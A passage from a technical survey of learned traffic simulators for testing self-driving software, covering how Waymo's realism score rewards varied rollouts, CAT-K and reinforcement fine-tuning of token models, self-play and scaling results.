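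Philion and colleagues use this asymmetry to explain why Trajeglish scored best at a temperature of 1.5 under the original 2023 rules, even though that temperature distorts the probabilities the model has learned. After Waymo corrected the collision and off-road calculations, the best temperature was 1, which scored 0.644, compared with 0.608 for 1.5. Most of the earlier gain from extra randomness had come from faults in the scoring.

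Montali and colleagues tested the effect of diversity directly with Wayformer. In one version, all 32 rollouts followed each road user's most likely path. In the other, the same model picked among its predicted paths according to their probabilities. Both versions replanned ten times a second:

| | Identical rollouts | Diverse rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Realism score | 0.338 | 0.421 |
| Average error (m) | 6.823 | 6.866 |
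| minADE (m) | 6.823 | 5.761 |
| Collision likelihood | 0.449 | 0.635 |
| Off-road likelihood | 0.305 | 0.413 |

The realism score rose by 25%, even though the average rollout came no closer to the log. Based on the published weights, roughly two-thirds of the gain comes from the collision and off-road features. When all 32 rollouts are identical, a car that wrongly crashes or leaves the road in one does so in all of them, and its likelihood drops almost to zero. When the rollouts vary, the likelihood drops less if some of them avoid the error. The experiment therefore shows that a model can raise its score by varying its rollouts, even if they don't reproduce the real range of human choices.

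Comparisons of identical and diverse rollouts have to use the same replanning rate, because Wayformer's identical rollouts scored far higher when it replanned only twice a second. Montali and colleagues also mention an 11% gain from diversity. That figure fits two results that Philion and colleagues list under the uncorrected rules, 0.425 for identical rollouts and 0.472 for diverse ones. The identical rollouts in that pair have the same minADE, 2.498 metres, as the run that replanned twice a second.

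### Rare behaviour in 32 rollouts

If a manoeuvre has a 1% chance of happening in each rollout, the chance that it is absent from all 32 is $0.99^{32}$, or about 72%.

| True frequency | Scenes where no rollout contains it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 1% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

In most scenes, a model that performs the manoeuvre as often as real drivers do therefore looks the same as one that never performs it. The matching model would need 299 rollouts to have a 95% chance of producing the manoeuvre at least once. The probability estimates are also coarse. For a yes-or-no feature such as a collision, the scoring formula gives a probability of 0.3% if the event appears in no rollout and 3.4% if it appears in one, so it cannot give an estimate of 1%.

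Averaging over 44,920 test scenes does not solve this, because the calculation estimates probabilities separately for each scene. As in the earlier example of unforeseeable crashes, the average can even favour a model that leaves out rare events. The benchmark is therefore a poor measure of behaviour at the 1% level, which matters a great deal in safety testing.

Token models could avoid part of the problem because they assign a probability to every recorded movement without sampling. WOSAC doesn't collect these probabilities, and they would describe only the model's predictions from recorded histories, not its behavior after its own mistakes.

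### Whether further training narrows behaviour

Many leading models receive further training after learning to imitate the logs. Training for a higher reward could make a model repeat a few safe, high-scoring futures. In RLFTSim, which uses the realism score as its reward, the score on the full validation set rose from 0.7804 to 0.7830, while minADE worsened from 1.302 to 1.315 metres. The standard error of each minADE is about 0.004 metres, so the increase in minADE is probably real, but it is only about 1%.

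A worse minADE can mean that the rollouts are less spread out or that all of them have moved away from the log. Ahmadi and colleagues also report average errors for a fifth of the validation scenes, which help to separate the two:

| Reward in further training | Average error (m) | minADE (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SMART) | 2.59 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| Realism score | 2.55 | 1.31 | 1.24 |
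| Collisions, off-road driving and distance from log | 2.39 | 1.32 | 1.07 |

With both rewards, the average rollout moved closer to the log while the closest rollout moved further away, which suggests less spread. The effect is slight for the realism reward and clearer when the reward includes distance from the log, because that reward penalises any simulated driver who chooses differently from the recorded driver. The model did not necessarily lose any realistic manoeuvres. Collisions fell from 5.67% to 4.53% under the realism reward, so some of the lost variety may have been crashes.

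Results for SMART-R1 are less clear. On a validation sample of about 880 scenes, its reinforcement learning stage raised minADE from 1.398 to 1.422 metres, but a second round of supervised training without reinforcement learning raised it almost as much, to 1.419. Differences this small could be noise in a sample of that size. On the full test set, the finished model had a minADE of 1.289 metres, compared with 1.393 for the original SMART, so further training does not necessarily make minADE worse.

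Fine-tuning with CAT-K can restore variety to a model's rollouts. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* includes an experiment with a single vehicle whose network chose among 16 continuous options. Before fine-tuning, its most likely path was on average 1.362 metres from the logged path, and the closest of 32 random rollouts was 1.354 metres away, so sampling added almost no variety. After fine-tuning, these distances fell to 1.310 and 0.691 metres.

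These are all indirect measurements. Neither Ahmadi and colleagues nor Pei and colleagues compare rollouts with each other before and after reinforcement learning, as the *BITS* measure would, or count how often each manoeuvre occurs. Ahmadi and colleagues show that a model trained only by imitation can have too little variety in its behaviour. In their examples, the original SMART always stopped at one red light where it could also have turned right, and always turned right at one stop sign where it could have gone left. They also chose alternative destinations by hand for 100 scenes in which the recorded vehicle had several valid options. The original model passed within 2 metres of the alternative destination 43% of the time. Four versions trained to head for a given destination did so between 51% and 75% of the time.

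## Training on the model's own rollouts

A traffic model is ordinarily trained only on situations that real drivers got into. In simulation, its own mistakes soon lead it into situations missing from that data, a problem called covariate shift. Rolling matching teaches a network to correct rounding errors of a few centimetres, but not the larger errors that follow a bad choice. Researchers address those larger errors either by adding noise to the training data or by letting the model drive during training and correcting its actions.

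### How a small error grows

Suppose a simulated car 1.9 metres wide is travelling at 10 metres per second in the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with 80 centimetres to spare on each side. The model picks a token that leaves the car pointing one degree too far to the right. The car drifts sideways by 17 centimetres a second, and a little over a second later it is 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane.

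Real drivers are often 20 centimetres off centre, but by then they have usually begun to steer back. The logs therefore contain few cars that are 20 centimetres off and still pointing away from the centre, so the network has had little training on this situation. It may even treat the drift as the start of a manoeuvre, because many recorded cars that move steadily to the right are pulling over or about to turn. If its next outputs increase the angle to two degrees, the drift doubles to 35 centimetres a second and the car crosses the edge of the lane less than two seconds later.

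Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much such errors can cost. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step as long as it is in familiar situations, and that a single mistake can spoil every later step. In a rollout of $T$ steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

$$\varepsilon\,(T+(T-1)+\dots+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate $\varepsilon$ of 1% and $T=16$ half-second steps, the limit is 1.36 spoiled steps. Doubling the length of the simulation raises it to 5.28, nearly four times as many, so the number of spoiled steps can grow with the square of the length. If the model can always get back on course within $u$ steps, each mistake spoils at most $u$ of them and the limit is $\varepsilon uT$. For $u=2$, this gives 0.32 spoiled steps in the shorter simulation and 0.64 in the longer one, so the limit grows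 only in proportion to the length. These are worst cases, and a car that drifts slightly on an empty road may cause no problems.

To get the slower growth, a model has to learn what to do in the situations it reaches itself. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a method for this called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). Engineers run the current model, have an expert supply the right action for each situation it gets into, add these examples to the training data and train the model again. For traffic, there is no such expert, because nobody can ask the drivers in the Waymo recordings what they would have done from a position they were never in. The methods below differ mainly in what they use in place of the expert.

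### Adding noise to the tokens

The simplest substitute is to displace the recorded road users on purpose. When Philion and colleagues prepare training data for Trajeglish, they don't always convert a movement into the closest token. They draw a token at random, with a probability that falls with its distance $d_i$ from the real movement:

$$q_i\propto e^{-d_i/\sigma}$$

For example, if three tokens miss the logged position by 1, 2 and 4 centimetres and $\sigma$ is 2 centimetres, their probabilities are 55%, 33% and 12%. Nucleus sampling removes tokens that are too far off. The training target for the next step is still the token that ends closest to the logged position, so the network learns to steer back from a displaced position.

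SMART, by Wu and colleagues, uses a cruder version that picks one of the few closest tokens. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* points out that SMART also learns to predict the next noisy token rather than the one that leads back to the log. Its noise therefore makes the data more varied but doesn't directly teach recovery.

Philion and colleagues found that noise made rollouts slightly better when Trajeglish controlled every road user. However, noise can also make road users less responsive, because each receives noisy positions for all the others. A car braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, moves only 2 centimetres less in each tenth of a second than in the one before. Noise of a few centimetres hides the start of such braking, so the network learns to give less weight to small changes in other vehicles' movements. In a test, the braking vehicle is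 often the tested vehicle, the one road user the model doesn't control. Philion and colleagues also saw less benefit from noise in that setting.

For SMART, noise helped when the training recordings came from nuPlan and the test recordings from Waymo, but not when both came from Waymo. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned copies of SMART with each kind of noise and tested them on 880 scenes. The realism score fell from 0.7581 to 0.7562 with Trajeglish's noise and to 0.7556 with SMART's. Stronger noise, drawn from the 32 closest tokens, lowered it to 0.7401 and 0.7314, respectively.

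The paper's explanation is that the noise is unrelated to the mistakes the model makes. It displaces cars in ways the model never would and leaves out some of the ways the model does. Trajeglish's method scored 0.7596 when it used the model's own probabilities to choose among the five closest tokens, which supports this explanation.

### Staying close to the log with CAT-K

A more direct approach is to let the model drive during training and teach it, at every step, the token that leads back to the recorded trajectory. This works if a car has drifted 20 centimetres, but not if it has gone straight on at a junction where the recorded driver turned left, because returning would then require a swerve across the junction that no driver would make.

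CAT-K, short for "closest among top-K", avoids the problem by limiting how far the rollout can stray:

1. Train the model on the logs in the ordinary way until it is reasonably good.
2. Put every road user at its recorded starting position.
3. At each half-second step, find the $K$ tokens that the model considers most probable for each road user.
4. From the whole vocabulary, find the token that would bring the road user closest to its next recorded position, and save it as the right answer.
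5. Move the road user with the token that would bring it closest to that position out of the $K$ probable ones only.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the log ends, then train the network to give the saved answers a higher probability.

In symbols, let $s_t$ be the road user's simulated state, $\hat s_{t+1}$ its next recorded state, $f(s_t,x_c)$ the state that token $c$ leads to, $d$ the corner distance and $V$ the vocabulary. The token that moves the road user, $c_t$, and the one that serves as the answer, $\hat c_t$, are

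$$c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{top-}K} d\big(f(s_t,x_c),\hat s_{t+1}\big),\qquad \hat c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,V} d\big(f(s_t,x_c),\hat s_{t+1}\big)$$

Suppose that all $K$ probable tokens would leave a car at least 8 centimetres to the right of its recorded position. CAT-K moves the car using the closest of them, which leaves it 8 centimetres off, but saves as the training target a token that would have ended almost exactly on the recorded position. At the next step, the target is a token that brings the car back to the left. The training data now contain an error the model is prone to, along with its correction. At the junction, the rollout turns left with the recorded driver as long as some left-turning tokens are among the $K$, even if the model assigns a higher probability to going straight. The model needs ordinary training first so that its $K$ most probable tokens include ones close to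 what the driver did.

When $K$ is 1, the model follows its most probable token. When $K$ covers the whole vocabulary, the rollout follows the log and the method is the same as ordinary training. Finding the rollout closest to the log over $T$ steps would require searching $K^{T}$ combinations, about $10^{24}$ for $T=16$ and $K=32$, so CAT-K picks the closest token at each step instead.

*Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared several values of $K$ with other ways of training on rollouts, starting each time from the same model:

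| Further training | Realism score (880 scenes) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 |
| More ordinary training | 0.7590 |
| Always the most probable token | 0.6361 |
| Random choice among the top 5 | 0.6478 |
| Same, without rollouts that strayed far from the log | 0.6860 |
| CAT-K, $K=5$ | 0.7423 |
| CAT-K, $K=16$ | 0.7604 |
| CAT-K, $K=32$ | 0.7616 |
| CAT-K, $K=40$ | 0.7617 |
| CAT-K, $K=64$ | 0.7602 |

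Training on free rollouts made the model much worse, and discarding the worst rollouts reversed only part of the decline. Results for $K$ from 16 to 64 differ too little to matter in a sample of this size, so $K$ doesn't need careful tuning above a certain minimum. With $K=5$, the method did worse than no further training, probably because five tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 often include none that follows the recorded driver's motion.

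### How much of the gain came from CAT-K

The paper's best-known result is that a small model trained with CAT-K beat a much larger one. Under the 2024 rules, the published version of SMART with 7 million parameters scored 0.7591 on Waymo's test set, and the version with 102 million scored 0.7614. With CAT-K, the small model scored 0.7702.

Most of that 0.0111 improvement came from changes other than CAT-K. The researchers, at NVIDIA and Stanford, had also rebuilt the token vocabulary from more trajectories, removed SMART's noise, changed the training schedule and sampled from more tokens. With ordinary training alone, their retuned small model scored 0.7671, already higher than the large model. CAT-K added the last 0.0031 and took about 25 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Wu and colleagues had gained slightly less, 0.0023, by making the model 14 times larger. But nobody gave the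 large model the same retuning, so we can't tell from this comparison how the two models would rank if both had it.

In the paper's single-vehicle experiment, CAT-K reduced the share of runs with a collision from 5.7% to 4.2% and off-road driving from 0.53% to 0.35%. Free rollouts with a distance filter did just as well on collisions here (4.1%) but increased off-road driving to 0.76%. A single vehicle with a roughly known destination has fewer reasonable futures than a junction full of people, so a free rollout is less likely to diverge from the log.

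CAT-K's design has two weaknesses. First, every road user stays near its recorded path, so the model isn't trained to recover in a future that differs from the log, such as one in which the tested vehicle has stopped in the middle of the junction. Second, the training loss depends only on the probability of the right token. If the model gives too much probability to a token that is 20 centimetres off, the loss is the same whether the error leads towards an empty verge or into a cyclist.

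### Choosing a reward

Reinforcement learning can take the cyclist into account. The model generates complete rollouts, a formula gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the tokens in high-reward rollouts more probable and those in low-reward rollouts less so. The basic version, REINFORCE, changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$g=\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

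where $\tau_i$ is one of $N$ rollouts, $R_i$ its reward and $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ the probability that the model gives it. Only the probability has to be differentiable, so the reward can depend on yes-or-no events such as collisions. Ordinary training can't use those directly, because a slight change in the parameters usually leaves the number of collisions as it was and gives no hint of which way to go.

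The hard part is finding a formula for how closely a simulated driver behaves like a person. One candidate is the distance between the rollout and the recorded log. Ahmadi and colleagues object that this stops being useful once the rollout has diverged. If the simulated driver is in a dangerous situation that the recorded driver never faced, hurrying back to the recorded path may be the least realistic thing to do. Another candidate is a penalty for collisions and leaving the road, but a car can avoid both by crawling or not moving.

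Waymo's realism score covers more kinds of behaviour and doesn't require each movement to happen at the recorded time. However, it is a single number for a group of 32 rollouts, so the training program can't use it to identify which rollouts were good. Scoring smaller groups would give more numbers, but each would be less reliable.

### The leave-one-out reward

For RLFTSim, Ahmadi and colleagues solved this by measuring how much each rollout contributes to its group. They remove one rollout at a time and compute the score of those that are left. If $S_{-i}$ is the score without rollout $i$, that rollout's reward is

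$$R_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}S_{-j}\;-\;S_{-i}$$

A rollout gets a positive reward if removing it worsens the score more than removing an average one. The rewards in each group add up to zero, so a scene that is hard for every rollout doesn't give them all negative rewards.

For example, suppose the recorded car stays on the road, and the simulated car does too in three of four rollouts but leaves the road in the fourth. Removing the fourth rollout gives an off-road likelihood of 1 (ignoring smoothing), because the other three all match the recording. Removing any other rollout gives 0.67, because only two of the remaining three match. The average over the four removals is 0.75, so the fourth rollout gets 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 and each of the others gets about +0.08, before multiplying by the feature's weight.

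The reward also depends on what the other rollouts contain. Suppose the recorded car waits and then drives off, but it moves in only one of the four rollouts. Removing that rollout leaves the histogram without any of the higher speeds, and the score drops sharply, so the rollout earns a large reward. If the car drove off in the same way in all four, none of them would earn much. The reward therefore helps somewhat to keep the model's rollouts varied, which it wouldn't do if each rollout were scored against the log by itself.

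Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, on average, their update moves the model towards a higher expected score for a group of $N-1$ rollouts. They train with $N=4$, so the model learns to do well in groups of three, while Waymo scores it in groups of 32. They also show that the variance of the reward falls roughly as $1/N^2$, whereas it hardly falls when each rollout is scored separately. Part of that fall occurs simply because each rollout contributes less to a larger group, which makes its reward smaller. The performance of the trained models is a better basis for comparing the two rewards, and it gives the leave-one-out reward a small advantage.

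A second term in training keeps the model close to the base model it started from by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their token probabilities. Without this penalty, the model could lose much of what it learned from the logs while improving on a few features in the score. Ahmadi and colleagues adjust the strength of the penalty during training to hold the divergence near 0.01 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If the base model were equally likely to brake or carry on, a divergence of 0.01 nats would let the probability of braking rise only to about 57%.

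### What each reward did

To compare rewards, Ahmadi and colleagues trained the same 7-million-parameter SMART with each of them and tested the results on all 44,097 validation scenes:

| Reward | Realism score | Motion | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.7804 | 0.4904 | 0.8032 | 0.9167 |
| Realism score, leave-one-out | 0.7830 | 0.4924 | 0.8070 | 0.9182 |
| Realism score, each rollout separately | 0.7821 | 0.4913 | 0.8065 | 0.9169 |
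| Collisions, off-road driving and distance from log | 0.7803 | 0.4896 | 0.8039 | 0.9162 |
| Distance from log | 0.7801 | 0.4897 | 0.8032 | 0.9161 |
| Collisions and off-road driving | 0.7786 | 0.4891 | 0.8037 | 0.9117 |

Penalties for collisions and off-road driving made the traffic less realistic by this measure, though they did what they were designed to do. On a fifth of the validation scenes, the share of road users that collided fell from 5.67% to 4.51%, and the share that left the road fell from 15.14% to 13.95%. (On that subset the realism score did not fall but stayed at 0.7769.)

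Most of the loss on the full set is in the map features, probably because the recordings contain many off-road events, and a model that learns to avoid all off-road movement no longer reproduces them. The penalty is the same for a car that mounts the kerb and a person who belongs there, whereas the realism score compares each road user with its own recording.

The realism reward reduced collisions to 4.53%, almost the same level as the reward designed to reduce them. It therefore seems the better choice for testing self-driving software, because it does less harm to everything else.

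All these changes are small. Ahmadi and colleagues compared the models scene by scene and found that the leave-one-out reward was better than every alternative by more than chance would explain, but its gain of 0.0026 over the base model is about as large as the gain Wu and colleagues got from a larger network. CAT-K did nearly as well as reinforcement learning when Ahmadi and colleagues ran both from one base model on the smaller set of scenes. It raised the score from 0.7769 to 0.7810, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.7818. CAT-K did better on motion and map features, and reinforcement learning did better on interaction, which fits the idea that a reward can account for collisions in a way that closeness to the log can't.

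Both methods peaked after about half a pass through the training data. After five passes, CAT-K's score had fallen back to 0.7798. Reinforcement learning closed only 9% of the gap to the ceiling of 0.8293, which is the score that copies of the log get on these scenes.

Reinforcement learning helped more when the base model was worse. It raised the score of a version of SMART trained for only one pass through the data from 0.7507 to 0.7642. That is still well below the fully trained model's score before any reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning does not make up for too little imitation training. The method also raised the score of TrafficBots V1.5, which doesn't use tokens, from 0.7174 to 0.7231.

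### SMART-R1 and human preferences

SMART-R1 combines the two methods. Pei and colleagues train SMART with CAT-K, then with the realism score as a reward, then with CAT-K again to restore anything learned from the logs that was lost in the second stage. Their reward is simpler than RLFTSim's. They subtract a fixed 0.77, roughly the model's average score, from the rollout's score and make its tokens more probable if the result is positive. They also add a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

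A fixed threshold is not adjusted for the difficulty of a scene, so nearly everything the model does counts as good in an easy scene and bad in a hard one. The score is also sensitive to the choice of threshold. On 880 scenes, the model scored 0.7734 after the first round of CAT-K. Reinforcement learning then gave 0.7740 with a threshold of 0.77, but 0.7735 with 0.76 and 0.7727 with 0.78. The final round of CAT-K brought the score to 0.7746. In a sample this small, the order of such close results could be due to chance.

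On the full test set, which gives firmer evidence, CAT-K accounts for nearly three-quarters of SMART-R1's gain over the original SMART, and the additional stages account for the rest.

Pei and colleagues also tried three standard algorithms for training language models, and all of them made the traffic less realistic. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict rewards, lowered the score from 0.7734 to 0.7611. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each rollout's reward with the average of its group, lowered it to 0.7701. They attribute GRPO's result to this comparison, which they say can favour the best behaviour in a group even when the whole group is poor. That can't be the whole explanation, because RLFTSim also compares rollouts within a group and its score rose. GRPO differs from RLFTSim in other ways, such as dividing by the spread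 of the rewards, which magnifies tiny differences when all the rollouts are about equally good. The settings each team chose may matter just as much.

The third algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of rollouts to make the preferred rollout in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable. The score fell to 0.7682.

The preferences used to train language models usually come from people, but people are slow to rank traffic simulations. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a preliminary finding by Tian and Goel that one ranking can take a person more than 40 seconds. At that speed, a single ranking for each of Waymo's 486,995 training windows would take about 5,400 hours. Tian and Goel's own method instead derives preferences automatically from the recorded driving. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, this method has to generate many more rollouts than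 it uses. It also learns from a fixed collection of rollouts, which no longer reflect the model's current mistakes as the model changes.

### Imagined traffic has to react too

Training on rollouts teaches a model little about interaction if the other road users in the rollout don't respond to its actions. *ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in the driving simulator CARLA. Its traffic model, which doesn't use tokens, proposes several complete paths for a vehicle and gives each a confidence score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the scores after simulating where each path would lead. In RIFT, the method *ForSim* builds on, only the first step of this simulation is reactive. After that, the vehicle keeps to its path and the other vehicles don't respond to it.

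ForSim replans at every imagined step. The vehicle chooses the new path closest to the one under evaluation, so a path that began as an overtaking manoeuvre remains one. A separate network updates its predictions for other road users. Collisions fell from 6.83 per kilometre with RIFT to 3.95 with ForSim, but these figures varied by 2.62 and 1.57 respectively across three training runs, so the true difference could be much smaller. The model before reinforcement learning had 5.06 collisions per kilometre but got little more than half as far along its routes.

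It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from other vehicles reacting. When Chen and colleagues predicted the other vehicles' movements only once, at the start, the trained traffic had slightly fewer collisions (3.41 per kilometre) than when the predictions were continually updated, but it spent about seven times as much time off the road.

Chen and colleagues make a related criticism of CAT-K, that it trains on one rollout per scene, so training covers only one of the things a driver might have done. Reinforcement learning exposes token models to several, in rollouts where all the road users react to one another. But the model also drives the tested vehicle in these rollouts, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes. It may not learn to cope with a vehicle whose software behaves in ways the model never would.

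### Starting from self-play

All the methods so far begin with imitation and then let the model practise, whereas self-play puts practice first. Many copies of an untrained driver share a simulated road and learn by trial and error. Ahmadi and colleagues describe an earlier system by Cornelisse and Vinitsky in which each driver gets the end point of a recorded trajectory as its destination and earns a reward for reaching it.

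Covariate shift hardly arises in self-play, because the drivers learn only from situations that they and their copies have created. A driver that drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb has done so thousands of times in training and has learned what happens next. But such a reward doesn't require the drivers to behave like people, so copies of one driver can settle on conventions that work among themselves but that no human driver would follow, such as passing very close to each other.

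Some human data can make drivers trained by self-play more realistic. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a token model trained on logs as a reference. During self-play, a driver earns extra reward for movements that are probable under the reference model and is penalized when its own probabilities differ from the reference's. RLFTSim uses the same kind of penalty to preserve realism that its model already has, whereas SPACeR's driver starts with none and acquires it through training. The driver can be a much smaller network than the reference, which is needed only during training.

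*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the June 2026 paper discussed earlier in connection with driving quality, raised the realism score of self-play by 0.045 by adding a small amount of human data. That is more than half of the gap between pure self-play and a SMART model trained further on its own rollouts. None of the rewards described above changed the score of a fully trained token model by even a fifth as much.

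The choice between self-play and imitation for simulated traffic depends on the purpose of the test. Self-play drivers should cope better when the tested vehicle behaves strangely, because they often meet strange situations in training. They are less suitable for testing how the vehicle's software handles ordinary human carelessness, because they lose most of that carelessness through trial and error.

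### Learning the score's faults

RLFTSim and SMART-R1 train their models on the same score that is later used to evaluate them, so the models may also learn the score's flaws. For instance, a model could leave out unforeseeable crashes, or mistime a manoeuvre without lowering its score.

Ahmadi and colleagues accept part of this. They call the score a proxy for realism and suspect that its weaknesses are one reason the top results have levelled off.

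The published results suggest that the damage so far is limited. CAT-K never uses the realism score in training, yet from the same base model it achieved 0.0041 of the 0.0049 that RLFTSim gained. Most of the improvement is therefore available to a method that has no opportunity to exploit the score. RLFTSim's average distance from the log, which the score leaves out, also improved slightly. And its collision rate of 4.53% is still a little above the 4.2% that Cornelisse measured in a sample of the recordings, so there is no sign that training has removed more collisions than it should. (That comparison is rough, because the scenes were different and she attributes nearly all the recorded collisions to labelling errors.)

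The tight limit on how far training can move the model from the base model probably helps. If training can raise an option's probability from 50% to at most 57%, the model can't move far towards an odd strategy, whatever the reward. The same limit restricts how much the model can improve, and a team that loosened it to climb the leaderboard would have less protection against odd strategies.

A better check would use something that played no part in training. For testing vehicles, the most relevant check is to let outside software drive one of the cars, as the ReactSim-Bench experiments did with the original SMART, and count how often the traffic hits that car before and after reinforcement learning. Neither Ahmadi and colleagues nor Pei and colleagues report such a test.

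## Model size, training data and pretrained language models

As developers make language models larger and train them on more text, the models' loss falls according to a power law. Each tenfold increase in model size, data or computing power cuts the reducible part of the loss by roughly the same percentage. Traffic models show a similar pattern, but public datasets of recorded traffic are too small for researchers to measure it over a wide range of scales.

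### Early results on public recordings

In 2023, Philion and colleagues trained versions of Trajeglish with about 15 and 35 million parameters on increasing amounts of data. The two performed equally well up to about half a billion tokens. The larger one began to outperform the smaller only near a billion tokens, which is all that WOMD contains at ten tokens a second. The researchers called the model "severely data-constrained" compared with language models.

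Wu and colleagues got round part of this limit in 2024 by pooling a billion half-second tokens, 68% of them from a private collection. They trained four sizes of SMART and found that the reducible loss fell with the number of parameters $N$ as

$$L\propto N^{-0.157}$$

so a model ten times larger had about 30% less of it. The larger versions also had longer vocabularies, which makes the next token harder to guess, so the formula may understate the benefit of size. The closed-loop scores rose too:

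| Parameters | Motion | Interaction | Map | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.423 | 0.782 | 0.835 | 8 hours |
| 7 million | 0.436 | 0.809 | 0.852 | 23 hours |
| 26 million | 0.442 | 0.817 | 0.864 | 3 days |
| 101 million | 0.457 | 0.819 | 0.872 | 1 week |

Nearly three-quarters of the improvement in interaction came from the first increase in size, from 1 to 7 million parameters. Wu and colleagues used only Waymo's recordings for the 2024 leaderboard, where going from 7 to 101 million parameters raised the realism score from 0.7591 to 0.7614. A later team gained more than three times as much just by retuning the 7-million-parameter model.

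*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied model size and the amount of training data together. The largest training set was eight times the size of the original, but it was made by augmentation, which alters existing recordings and adds no new driving. The table gives the loss on validation scenes (lower is better).

| Parameters | 10% of the data | All the data | Augmented data |
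|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | 1.72 | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| 3.7 million | 1.65 | 1.51 | 1.48 |
| 5.3 million | 1.66 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| 11.6 million | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

With a tenth of the data, tripling the model's size from 3.7 to 11.6 million parameters made almost no difference. The smallest model trained with augmented data did about as well as a model nearly five times its size trained without it. The largest model's loss was 1.37 on the augmented scenes it was trained on and 1.49 on validation scenes, so it had begun to memorise the training scenes.

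### Waymo's 447,000 hours

Waymo's 2025 report, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, uses 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers, nearly 800 times as much as its public dataset, WOMD. The team trained 84 MotionLM-type models, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, to predict the motion of eight road users over 11 seconds.

A fixed amount of computing can pay for a small model trained on many examples or a large one trained on few. The loss is high at both extremes and lowest somewhere in between. The team located this minimum for seven computing budgets $C$, and found that the best number of parameters $N$ and of training examples $D$ grew as

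$$N\propto C^{0.63\pm0.08},\qquad D\propto C^{0.44\pm0.06}$$

With ten times the computing power, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing budget, it is about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. The report suggests that this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to see enough unusual manoeuvres, and because driving probably requires less stored knowledge than language does.

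A pure power law did not quite fit the losses, because they flattened out at the largest budgets. Adding a constant gave a better fit:

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty,\qquad b<0$$

If $L_\infty$ measures how unpredictable people are, no model can get below it. This would not be a problem for a simulator, which needs accurate probabilities rather than certainty. But the constant may instead come from the training data. The examples overlap heavily, since a new one starts every 1.5 seconds, and they describe each scene with only a limited set of features.

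Models with lower loss also drove better in closed loop. Waymo briefly fine-tuned the models to follow a route and had each one drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time among road users that were replayed or controlled by learned models. A run failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute grew, but the range of compute tested was too narrow to establish a power law. Earlier studies often found that better forecasts did not lead to better driving, but they compared models of different designs, whereas Waymo changed only the scale.

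This is good evidence about planning but weaker evidence about simulated traffic. At every step, the planner sampled 128 possible paths and favoured one close to the average of the others, which filters out odd choices. A traffic simulator has to act on a randomly drawn path, even an odd one. Nobody has published a test at this scale in which the larger models control the traffic and outside software controls the tested vehicle.

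A driver model can also score well in closed-loop tests yet fail to anticipate danger. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly simple driver by imitation on growing numbers of Waymo scenes, and its realism and collision results levelled off after about 20,000. They then used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict from a network's internal activations where a nearby car will be one to four seconds later. Drivers trained on more data were better at disregarding irrelevant vehicles, but before near-collisions they often still registered the critical vehicle too late. The drivers also did worse when Jeon and colleagues removed other vehicles at random, although an emptier road should be easier. The drivers had probably learned to rely on some vehicles that were irrelevant to their own driving.

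### Moving to another dataset or city

A traffic model is more useful if engineers can use it in a city where they have few recordings. Wu and colleagues trained SMART only on nuPlan and tested it on WOMD, whose maps cover different areas. It scored 0.7210 under the 2024 rules, about the same as the diffusion model VBD (0.7200), which was trained on Waymo's recordings. SMART scored 0.7591 when trained on WOMD. The two versions of SMART differed proportionally more in minADE, which was 2.57 metres for the version trained on nuPlan and 1.41 metres for the one trained on WOMD.

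After one further pass of training on WOMD, the model's interaction score on validation scenes rose to 0.8087, slightly above the 0.8034 of a SMART trained only on WOMD. Its map score was also higher, but its motion score remained lower, at 0.431 compared with 0.454. Wu and colleagues think the two datasets record positions and headings with different accuracy, which would affect the motion score most.

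Philion and colleagues fine-tuned Trajeglish on nuScenes, a dataset about a thousand times smaller than WOMD that includes left-hand traffic in Singapore. The fine-tuned model predicted movements much better than one trained on nuScenes alone, and it trained faster. Updating the whole network worked better than LoRA, which trains only small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The comparison measures next-token prediction across all of nuScenes, so it doesn't show how the model would behave in closed loop on Singapore's roads.

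*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* tests whether a driving model can adapt to a new city without recordings of its traffic. A model trained to imitate Boston drivers reached its destination in 42% of Singapore scenes, with a realism score of 0.679. Copies of the model were then trained by driving together on Singapore's map, with no recordings of Singapore traffic. They were rewarded for reaching destinations and penalised for colliding, leaving the road, or no longer producing movements to which the original model gave a high probability. The success rate rose to over 90% and the realism score to about 0.765.

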